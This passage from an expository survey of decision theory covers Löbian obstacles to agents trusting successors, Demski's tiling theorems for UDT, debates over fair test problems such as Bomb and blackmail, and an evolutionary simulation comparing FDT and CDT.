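2. Let Y be a program that refuses the chocolate. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that Y is good.
3. PA also proves from Y's code that Y is not good, so PA is inconsistent.

If PA is sound, Bot 1 is good, but it still rejects its copy. It could accept successors that reason in a weaker theory than its own, since a strong theory can be used to show that a weaker one is trustworthy, but then each generation would have to use a weaker theory than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved.

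Payor's solution redefines "good" so that a program is good if it takes the chocolate and PA proves that each successor it accepts is good in this same new sense. Bot 2 takes the chocolate and accepts Y if PA proves that Y is good by the new definition. To show that Bot 2 is good, PA has to prove only the trivial statement that if PA proves Y good, then PA proves Y good, so Bot 2 accepts a copy of itself. It also accepts Bot 1 and every successor that Bot 1 would accept. If PA is sound, every program in the chain takes the chocolate.

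Bot 2 needs to know only that a proof will exist whenever a new successor appears, whereas Bot 1 needed a guarantee in advance that all future proofs would be reliable. Payor notes that the idea is at least 13 years old and that the fix is brittle. For instance, Bot 2 rejects a program that accepts Y when PA proves that PA proves Y good. That extra layer of proof is harmless if PA is sound, but Bot 2 cannot trust PA in general.

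### Replacing proof with probability

In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski reports having lost interest in the logical approach. Demski writes that results about expected value seem strong enough and need fewer suspicious-looking tricks. Payor suspects that anything that can be done here with probabilities could also be done in logic, once someone finds the missing pieces.

The case for probabilities goes back to *Probabilistic Löb theorem* (Armstrong, 2013), which replaces "PA proves P" with "P has a probability of at least 1 − a", for some small a. The usual proof of Löb's theorem then fails. A commenter adds that no other proof could work if Paul Christiano and colleagues were right that a coherent probability distribution can describe its own probabilities almost exactly. Any such distribution would be a counterexample to the probabilistic version of the theorem.

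This removes an obstacle but does not show that any agent trusts itself. Troll Bridge is another reason for caution, because Löb's theorem still applies to an agent that assigns probability 1 to whatever it can prove.

Using probabilities adds a difficulty, because small risks accumulate over a chain of successors. If each generation has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance that the first 1,000 are all safe is about 37%. One commenter on Payor's post suggests shrinking the permitted risk with each generation. If it starts at 0.5% and halves each time, the total risk stays below 1% however long the chain is.

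### A short proof for UDT 1.1

Demski and colleagues model self-modification as an action that forces the agent's response to some other observation. Each such action has an imitation that looks the same from outside but does not modify the agent. For example, a robot might rewire its circuits with a soldering iron or only pretend to. For any policy π, the "effective policy" eff(π) replaces each self-modification with its imitation and writes the forced responses directly into the policy, so the outward behaviour stays the same.

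Suppose an agent in counterfactual mugging can install a patch before the coin toss that makes it pay after heads. One policy is to install the patch and otherwise refuse to pay. The corresponding effective policy is to pretend to install the patch and then pay.

The theorem needs one assumption, Policy Fairness: two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Without some such assumption, the world could simply pay agents to rewrite themselves, and no decision rule would tile. The proof takes three steps:

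1. Let π be any policy that includes a self-modification. Since eff(π) includes none, applying "eff" again changes nothing: eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
2. So π and eff(π) have the same effective policy. By Policy Fairness, E_p(u | π* = π) = E_p(u | π* = eff(π)).
3. Every self-modifying policy is therefore matched by an equally good policy without self-modification, and UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

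In the mugging, both policies are worth $45, so a UDT 1.1 agent gains nothing from the patch. For a CDT agent, the patch raises the expected payoff from $0 to $45. The word "strictly" doesn't cover ties, so a UDT 1.1 agent might still install the patch when the two policies are worth the same. To rule that out, a designer has to add a tie-breaking rule.

Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every response, so no stage of the agent has to trust another. They want tiling results to respect what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Vingean principle, that an agent may have to trust a successor whose actions it can't predict. A designer who could foresee every move of a chess program would have little use for it. Reflective oracles don't meet this standard either, because an agent with one can look up what its successor will do.

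### Trust between separate decisions in UDT 1.0

UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, while still uncertain about the others, so it can satisfy the Vingean principle. But it sometimes has good reason to rewrite itself. If the agent with the red and green buttons is 80% sure at the first request that it will press red at the second, it expects at most $4 from pressing either button without rewriting itself. It expects $10 from pressing green and rewriting itself to press green again, so it chooses that.

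A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such cases. The simplest way is to assume that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent rates each of that policy's actions at least as highly as its own. The effective version of the agent's policy is always as good as the policy itself, so under this assumption the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues also prove this result, but they object that the agent's trust in itself then comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

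Their main theorem has the agent reason about its own decision procedure instead. Let o be what the agent observes now and o′ another observation. Action m is a self-modification available at o which forces the response c at o′, and m̂ is the imitation of m. Write V(x, y) for the expected utility, by the prior, of responding to o with x and to o′ with y. Throughout, x ranges over actions that do not modify the agent. The theorem makes five assumptions:

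- Limited Self-Modification: each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the response it forces is not itself a self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: modifying yourself is worth the same as performing the imitation when you would have given the forced response anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent expects "whatever response to o′ belongs to the best pair" to do at least as well as the best specific pair it could name.
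- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the best response to o′ considered alone is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it may not know which actions this leads to.

The proof starts with the value of the self-modification and shows that some ordinary action is worth at least as much:

| Step | Reason |
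|---|---|
| E_p(u \| π*(o) = m) = V(m̂, c) | Fine-Grained Fairness |
| ≤ max over x of V(x, c) | m̂ is one of the choices for x |
| ≤ max over x and y of V(x, y) | c is one of the choices for y |
| ≤ max over x of V(x, "the y in the best pair") | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| = max over x of V(x, "the best y alone") | Action Coordination |
| = max over x of E_p(u \| π*(o) = x) | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

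The phrases in quotation marks are descriptions that the agent can use without knowing which action they refer to. In the last step, the agent is already certain that its response to o′ will be the best one considered alone, so this condition can be dropped. The button example violates Action Coordination because red is the best response considered alone, while green belongs to the best pair.

### Knowing the value of a choice before making it

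Demski and colleagues regard Faith in Joint Argmax as a serious weakness. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The theorem satisfies the Vingean principle in form, because the agent doesn't have to predict its action, but the agent must still estimate the action's value as well as if it could predict the action.

Suppose an agent has found a route home worth 10 and can commit now to taking it tonight. If it leaves the decision until tonight, it will take whichever route its calculations rank first. It hasn't done those calculations yet, and it thinks there is a 25% chance that they will favor a route worth only 6. It therefore expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9 from leaving the decision open and 10 from committing, so it commits. Faith in Joint Argmax rules this out by requiring the agent to expect at least 10 from leaving the decision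 open.

An agent that expected 12 would also satisfy the assumption, so overconfidence helps an agent tile. Proving that an agent would keep its decision rule therefore doesn't show that the rule is good.

The other weakness they admit is that the agent must hold expectations about its own expectations. Christiano and colleagues devised a framework in which such self-reference is consistent, but no computer can run it. Logical inductors are a computable alternative, and Demski and colleagues conjecture that a logical inductor meeting extra conditions would support a more realistic theorem.

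They also call the limits on self-modification "obviously severe". In their model, a modification always works and always forces a specific response, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that hands control to a program whose output it can't predict. Diffractor's *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* gives an example of why this matters. An agent earns a reward for doing the hamster dance. It is fairly sure of the steps, and another program knows them perfectly. If the agent could compute the program's next move, it could copy that move and keep its own decision rule, but otherwise it may prefer to become the program, even though the environment is fair.

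Demski and colleagues expect to relax these limits but not remove them. An agent that learns from experience can't find out how good a permanent change is, because at any time it has seen only some of the consequences.

### Errors that vanish on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to replace the exact knowledge that the 2025 theorem assumes with estimates that improve over time. It appeared on the personal site of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics who gives no surname there. Ed is probably Eduard Kapelko, because the site lists a paper on "cyclic ablation" and Kapelko is the sole author of *Cyclic Ablation* (2025).

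The chain of inequalities above uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, so if the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most ε, the final comparison is also off by at most ε. In the route example, the agent underestimates this value by 1, which is also the most it can gain by forcing its later choice.

The agent then faces the same problem over many rounds and learns as a boundedly rational inductive agent does. Some hypothesis promises almost the full value of the best pair of responses, and the agent has to keep testing it as long as its own estimates are lower. As a result, the average amount by which the agent underestimates that value tends to zero. Errors in the last two steps of the chain add to this one, and they also tend to zero on average if the agent's beliefs about the relevant comparisons become accurate.

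An agent's average error can shrink toward zero even if it never stops making errors. Suppose the agent underestimates its later choice by 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Over 10,000 rounds this happens 100 times, for an average error of 0.01, and the average keeps falling as the rounds continue. In any of those 100 rounds the agent might strictly prefer to rewrite itself, and if the rewrite were permanent, it would lose its original rule after just one.

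The main version also assumes that the agent's response to one observation carries no information about its response to the other. The proof needs this assumption. Suppose action A earns 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the other response, and action B earns 0.8 or 0.1 in the same two cases. A is better in both cases. But if A always accompanies the response that makes it worth 0.2, and B always accompanies the response that makes it worth 0.8, an agent that conditions on its action should choose B. The argument for A has the same form as the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Connections between responses can also lead a UDT 1.0 agent to press green twice, so the assumption excludes cases that UDT's supporters care about.

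We can drop the assumption if the agent commits to exploring every combination of ordinary responses infinitely often, but more and more rarely. The agent can then learn how much reward a self-modification would bring without carrying it out, because it can imitate the modification and then give the response that the modification would have forced. This partly answers the worry about learning from permanent changes when a change affects a single response. Exploring this way requires a problem that repeats with stable average rewards, so an agent that acts only once can't do it. Some combinations may also be too dangerous to try even once.

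Without exploration, the agent can check whether its preferred response is best no matter what it does at the other observation. The guarantee covers only situations that pass this check, and the best available policy may not pass it.

### Accidental damage and unfamiliar successors

Agents can also change by accident. A robot that climbs a ladder may fall and damage its processor, though nobody would call climbing self-modification. Demski's second paper on the subject, *Communication & Trust* (2025), therefore assumes that the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski describes this as an incremental improvement on the March 2025 theorems, which treated self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always worked. According to Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), the project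 began when Garrabrant suggested that the theorems might improve if different instances of a UDT agent could communicate.

A successor that reasons with its own logical inductor is a harder case. *Tiling Without Omniscience* proves its result by valuing both the modified and the unmodified agent at one set of prices, and leaves open what happens when there are two sets. Demski's page at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, describes a related question that Demski has taken up for 2026. In Demski's model, one logical inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy and another that of AI, and the problem is to determine when one should trust the other.

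## Deciding which test problems are fair

The tiling theorems assume that agents gain nothing from the mere act of rewriting themselves. The wider case for FDT and UDT needs a similar assumption, because their supporters argue from how well agents perform. FDT agents usually earn far more in Newcomb's problem than CDT agents do. This is evidence for FDT only if Newcomb's problem is a fair test, and it's easy to invent a problem that favors any given theory.

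### Predictors that reward a way of reasoning

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule that tells an agent to pick whichever action comes first in the alphabet. The rule generally works badly, but it does very well if a reliable predictor rewards the agents that follow it and punishes everyone else. Defenders of CDT, including James Joyce, view Newcomb's problem similarly. They argue that irrational people leave richer because the predictor rewards irrationality, and that their wealth is no reason to imitate them.

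Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabet predictor responds to how an agent reaches its decision, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to the decision itself. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. In Newcomb's problem, anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, including the alphabetical agent, since "one box" comes before "two boxes". They add that "it rewards irrationality" can explain the success of a theory already known to be bad, but it can't show that one-boxing is irrational, because that is the point in dispute.

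They grant that no decision theory does best on every problem. A mind reader could pay $1,000,000 to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and FDT agents would get nothing. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals on fair problems, and report that they couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem on which it loses.

They also admit that they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, yet the FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent may not. Intuitively, we should compare the FDT agent's performance in this game with a CDT agent's performance in a game that punishes acting like a copy of the CDT agent, but nobody has a general method for converting one game into the other.

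In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz questions what "depends" means in the fairness criterion. If it refers to evidence, EDT will often do better than FDT on fair problems. If it refers to what would happen if the agent acted differently, defenders of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. The criterion rules out the alphabet predictor, but it can't settle whether Newcomb's problem is fair, because the two sides disagree about what the payoff depends on.

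### Bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* contains the best-known case against FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The Right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The Left box holds a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation chose Right. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor, so it has no reputation to protect.

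Let V be the dollar value the agent places on its life, and compare two policies for what to do on seeing the bomb:

Take Right: expected loss of about $100

Take Left: expected loss of V / 10²⁴

Under the prior, taking Left is the better policy unless V is above $10²⁶. If V is $1,000,000, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares use for survival in their own examples, taking Left has an expected loss of $10⁻¹⁸. An FDT agent therefore takes Left, even though it can see the bomb and knows it will die. CDT and EDT agents pay the $100.

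MacAskill thinks any acceptable decision theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If the agent is certain what state the world is in and what each action will yield, it should take the action that yields the most. As MacAskill says, a similar principle for near-certainty would serve the same purpose if one objects that a good Bayesian is never certain of such things.

The recommended choice depends on what the simulated agent saw, as a commenter on the essay points out. If it saw an empty Left box, any sensible agent would have taken Left, so an agent that finds a bomb there knows that the predictor has made one of her rare mistakes. The best policy is then to take Left if it is empty and Right if it isn't, so a UDT agent that sees the bomb takes Right and pays the $100. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* removes the ambiguity by having Omega predict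 what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. In that version, FDT does recommend Left.

Defenders of FDT answer that an agent disposed to take Left will almost never see a bomb. Among a trillion trillion such agents, about one burns to death, and the others each save $100. Demski replies to MacAskill that nobody should pose a decision problem without a definite procedure for putting agents into it, which Demski calls the "construction". The construction of Bomb includes all the cases where Left is empty, and we should score agents on how they do across all the cases in the construction.

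MacAskill doubts that the prior is a sensible standard. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. MacAskill says you should choose avocado if you go by the prior. This objection fails because, as Demski explains, the best policy according to the prior is to choose whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer. UDT picks that policy, so you choose hummus.

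Bomb is harder to answer because the agent facing the bomb knows it is the exception for whom the policy goes wrong. It gains nothing from the $100 that other agents with the same policy saved.

### Advice for an agent and the design of an agent

Schwarz gives a milder case with the same structure. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it quiet by paying a blackmailer $1. Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse. A person who would refuse is less likely to be blackmailed, but you already have been, so you can no longer avoid it.

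FDT's response depends on the blackmailer's error rate. Suppose that ruin costs $1,000,000, that the blackmailer always targets people who would pay, and that she targets people who would refuse with probability e. A policy of paying then costs $1 and a policy of refusing costs 1,000,000e dollars on average, so FDT recommends refusing only if e is below one in a million. A commenter complained that Schwarz had ignored this. Schwarz answered that such an accurate blackmailer is possible, and that FDT still recommends that anyone she does blackmail accept ruin rather than pay $1.

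Among people who have received the blackmailer's demand, those who follow CDT do better, but those who follow FDT may do better over a whole lifetime because they receive fewer demands. Schwarz agrees that an engineer building an agent should look at the lifetime total, but denies that this total determines what a person facing the blackmailer should do. Schwarz thinks a better test is how well a theory does across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them.

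The engineer would not have to choose FDT either. If somebody punishes FDT agents, building one would be a mistake. The engineer could also build a CDT agent with different values. Suppose each twin in the original twin dilemma cares as much about the other's money as about her own. If the other twin cooperates, cooperating is worth $2,000,000 to her and defecting $1,001,000. If the other defects, cooperating is worth $1,001,000 and defecting $2,000. A CDT agent with these values cooperates. Similarly, a CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in to blackmail. One reader objected that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategy for reaching them. An engineer who has to serve goals fixed by someone else can't change the agent's values, but evolution could, and Schwarz was partly explaining why people refuse blackmail. These agents would still take both boxes in the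 transparent Newcomb problem, which Schwarz thinks almost never arises.

MacAskill distinguishes more generally between a standard that makes an act right and a procedure for choosing acts. In chess, the standard for winning is checkmate, but a player who wants to win follows rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be standards for acts, while most of the arguments for FDT concern which procedure gives the best results. If so, FDT isn't a rival to CDT and EDT. The best procedure also depends on what the world is like, and for humans it would mostly consist of rules of thumb. MacAskill prefers "global" CDT, which judges acts, characters and anything else by their effects. On this view, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even if the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates.

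*Coherent Care* is partly an argument against this compromise. Demski observes that the parts of an agent normally work together. An agent's decisions at different times should also serve common purposes, and good advice shouldn't set them against one another. Global CDT does this when it rates a disposition as right and the acts it produces as wrong. For a designer, the more practical problem is that global CDT gives two verdicts and the machine can run only one program.

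This doesn't show that taking the bomb is rational. Demski even allows an agent to refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging if it cares only about what happens in the real world. For such an agent, how the coin lands is part of its uncertainty about what it values. Demski says this part of the account isn't fully worked out.

### When the agent's beliefs match the problem

*Coherent Care* also gives a designer a more exact definition of a test, which builds on the idea of a construction:

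- A decision-point is a set of beliefs and preferences together with the actions available.
- A decision procedure is a function from decision-points to actions.
- A decision problem is a function from a decision procedure to a world and the utility achieved in it, possibly with some randomness.

On these definitions, an agent standing in front of a bomb is only a decision-point. A decision problem must also specify what happens to every possible procedure, including those that never encounter the bomb.

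A decision problem can run the procedure on a decision-point and use the answer, but it can't access the procedure's code. This excludes a predictor who scans brains for signs of CDT, but not every unfair problem. A predictor could still run the procedure on a hundred unrelated decision-points and pay only if it chose the alphabetically first option each time. Demski mentions that such extra runs could be forbidden too, but doesn't insist on it.

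A problem is calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs at each decision-point match what happens when an agent using that procedure faces the problem. If they don't match, the agent has received a false description, so blaming it for a bad result seems unfair. Demski gives two versions of this condition.

Observation calibration requires the agent's probabilities in each run of the procedure to equal P(· | o), where o is the observation associated with that run and P is the distribution over worlds that the problem produces for this procedure. The condition does not apply if o has probability zero.

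*Subjective-state calibration* requires the complete set of beliefs in each run to match how things stand across all the occasions on which the problem runs the procedure on those beliefs. These include occasions when a predictor is only imagining the agent.

The smoking lesion fails both conditions for a CDT agent. Suppose everyone enjoys smoking, half the population has the lesion, and the agent believes that nearly all smokers have it and nearly all non-smokers don't. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes, so only half of smokers have the lesion and the agent's belief is false. The two conditions give the same result because no one in this problem simulates the agent.

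The problem is no better as a test of EDT. If everyone refrains, there are no smokers, so the agent can't have an accurate estimate of how many smokers have the lesion. Demski suggests repairs that include a "trembling hand", a tiny chance of taking any action by accident. If the accidents are independent of the lesion, half of the accidental smokers have it. A calibrated EDT agent then sees no connection between smoking and cancer, so it smokes as well. The problem therefore doesn't expose an error that EDT makes and CDT avoids.

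David Lewis resisted this kind of argument when he defended CDT. He thought a decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational and don't know themselves well. Demski answers that nobody designs such flaws into an agent on purpose, and that even an agent without introspection can learn how it tends to behave. Demski also admits that real agents can be deeply mistaken about their circumstances, and is willing to give up calibration only in exchange for guarantees about learning.

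### Which condition favours which theory

The transparent Newcomb problem meets one of the two conditions but not the other. A perfect predictor runs the agent's decision procedure on the case where the agent sees that box B is full, and she puts $1 million in the box only if the procedure returns "one box".

An agent that would take both boxes finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000. This agent has zero probability of seeing box B full, so observation calibration doesn't constrain what it would believe if it did. When it sees an empty box, its beliefs are true. An agent that would take one box always sees a full box, and the box really is full. The problem is calibrated for both agents, so it is fair to compare their payoffs, and UDT does better because it gets $1,000,000 rather than $1,000.

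Subjective-state calibration fails for the agent that would take both boxes. The predictor runs its procedure on a state of certainty that box B is full, and box B is empty. To repair the problem, we have to weaken the belief to "box B appears to be full" and give the agent an accurate probability, p, that it exists only in the predictor's imagination. If it is imaginary, choosing one box fills the real box B and gains its real counterpart at least $999,000. If it is real, choosing one box costs it $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better when

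999,000p > 1,000(1 − p), that is, when p > 0.1%.

An agent that would take both boxes never sees a full box in a real run, so p is 1 for that agent. For an agent that would take one box, p is one half if imagined and real runs count equally. In both cases, a CDT agent that cares about its real counterpart's money should take one box, and it reaches this answer after updating on everything it sees.

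Observation calibration thus favours updateless theories. It allows problems in which a predictor imagines the agent seeing something that never happens, and in these problems the best policy can earn more than the acts that look best after updating. Subjective-state calibration favours updateful theories because it requires the agent's beliefs to contain the information needed to choose well after updating.

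Demski sees both conditions as meaningful but argues for UDT from observation calibration, which seems more general. Superconditioning treats almost any change of belief as a Bayesian update in a larger space of possibilities, so essentially every problem that meets the subjective-state condition can be reinterpreted as one that meets the observation condition. The reverse reinterpretation seems to require limits on what predictors may imagine, although Demski is open to the two conditions being equally general. Subjective-state calibration also needs a rule for weighing imagined runs against real ones, as the value of p shows, and Demski counts this against it.

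None of this answers MacAskill's objection. Bomb meets the observation condition because the rare agent who sees a bomb and takes Left is right that the bomb is there. The policy of taking Left also has the better average outcome, but MacAskill objects to judging the agent by that average.

Demski concedes that UDT has a drawback too, because a decision-point contains the agent's current beliefs but not its prior. In counterfactual mugging, whether to pay depends on how likely heads was beforehand, but the decision-point only includes that the agent is now certain of heads, so the procedure has to supply the prior itself. UDT therefore defines a best procedure for each observation-calibrated problem, but no single procedure that is best for all of them. CDT and EDT solve fewer problems, but they need only the decision-point, which for CDT must include causal information.

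The drawback is minor for designs that already include a prior, as many Bayesian designs do. Demski thinks it is serious if the agent's basic concepts can change between decisions, which matters for trust between humans and AI systems. One possible remedy is to store the prior in the decision-point alongside the current beliefs.

### An evolutionary test

One way to try to avoid these arguments is to let the theories compete. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates populations in which successful agents multiply. In each generation the agents play 100 rounds. The program then copies 1% of them and removes 1%, with high earners more likely to be copied and low earners more likely to be removed. It also switches 0.1% to a type chosen at random.

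The first game is a prisoner's dilemma among 10,000 agents. A third are Defectors, which stand in for CDT agents, a third are Cooperators, which always cooperate, and a third are FDT agents, which calculate their choice. If both players cooperate, each gets 7, and if both defect, each gets 4. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. Before choosing, each player receives a signal of the opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. At this accuracy, an FDT agent cooperates only when the signal indicates another FDT agent. In the first generation, the expected payoff per game is 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for Defectors and 3.1 for Cooperators, and FDT agents go on to dominate the population. With a signal accuracy of 60% or less, FDT agents always defect and spread no faster than Defectors, but at about 65% they eventually take over.

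FDT also took over when Defectors began with a large majority, but this depended on switching agents to random types. Without the switching, Defectors continued to outnumber FDT agents by about nine to one. The FDT agents began to cooperate only when the two types were about equally numerous. Their growth before then was not a sign of success, because random switching makes a rare type more common whether or not it earns more.

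This game is also unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's own standard, because it rewards agents for the theory they follow. The signal identifies the opponent's theory, not its action. A CDT agent that made all the same choices as an FDT agent would still usually send the signal "Defector", and FDT agents would then defect against it.

The second game, the transparent Newcomb problem, is better in this respect because the predictor responds to what the agent would do. Box A holds 1,000, box B holds 10,000 or nothing, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. An FDT agent expects 9,910 per round and a CDT agent 1,100. FDT took over so quickly that starting with only CDT agents made no difference after 200 generations. When Topper drew the payoffs and the accuracy at random, FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs. One-boxing earns more only when the accuracy is above H/(2H − L), where H is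 the amount box B can hold and L is the amount in box A. Below that, both types take both boxes and earn the same. The simulation confirms this arithmetic, which CDT's defenders never disputed.

In the third game, everyone guesses a number from 0 to 100 and tries to come closest to two thirds of the average guess. With equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and agents that guess at random, the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right, and the CDT agents guess 23.68. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. The CDT agents did worse because Topper programmed them to ignore one another when estimating the average, behaviour Topper calls "perhaps rather shallow". An agent can follow CDT and still predict what other CDT agents will guess, and with 10,000 players its own guess barely moves the average.

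The study leaves out EDT. It also gives the FDT agents a correct account of which choices depend on their own, so it doesn't test whether an agent could discover this. Nor can it settle the dispute over advice and design, because selection in the simulation is based on average earnings. In a 2019 comment, Schwarz had already agreed that selfish FDT agents often earn more on average across a population than selfish CDT agents, but denied that this is the right test of a decision theory.
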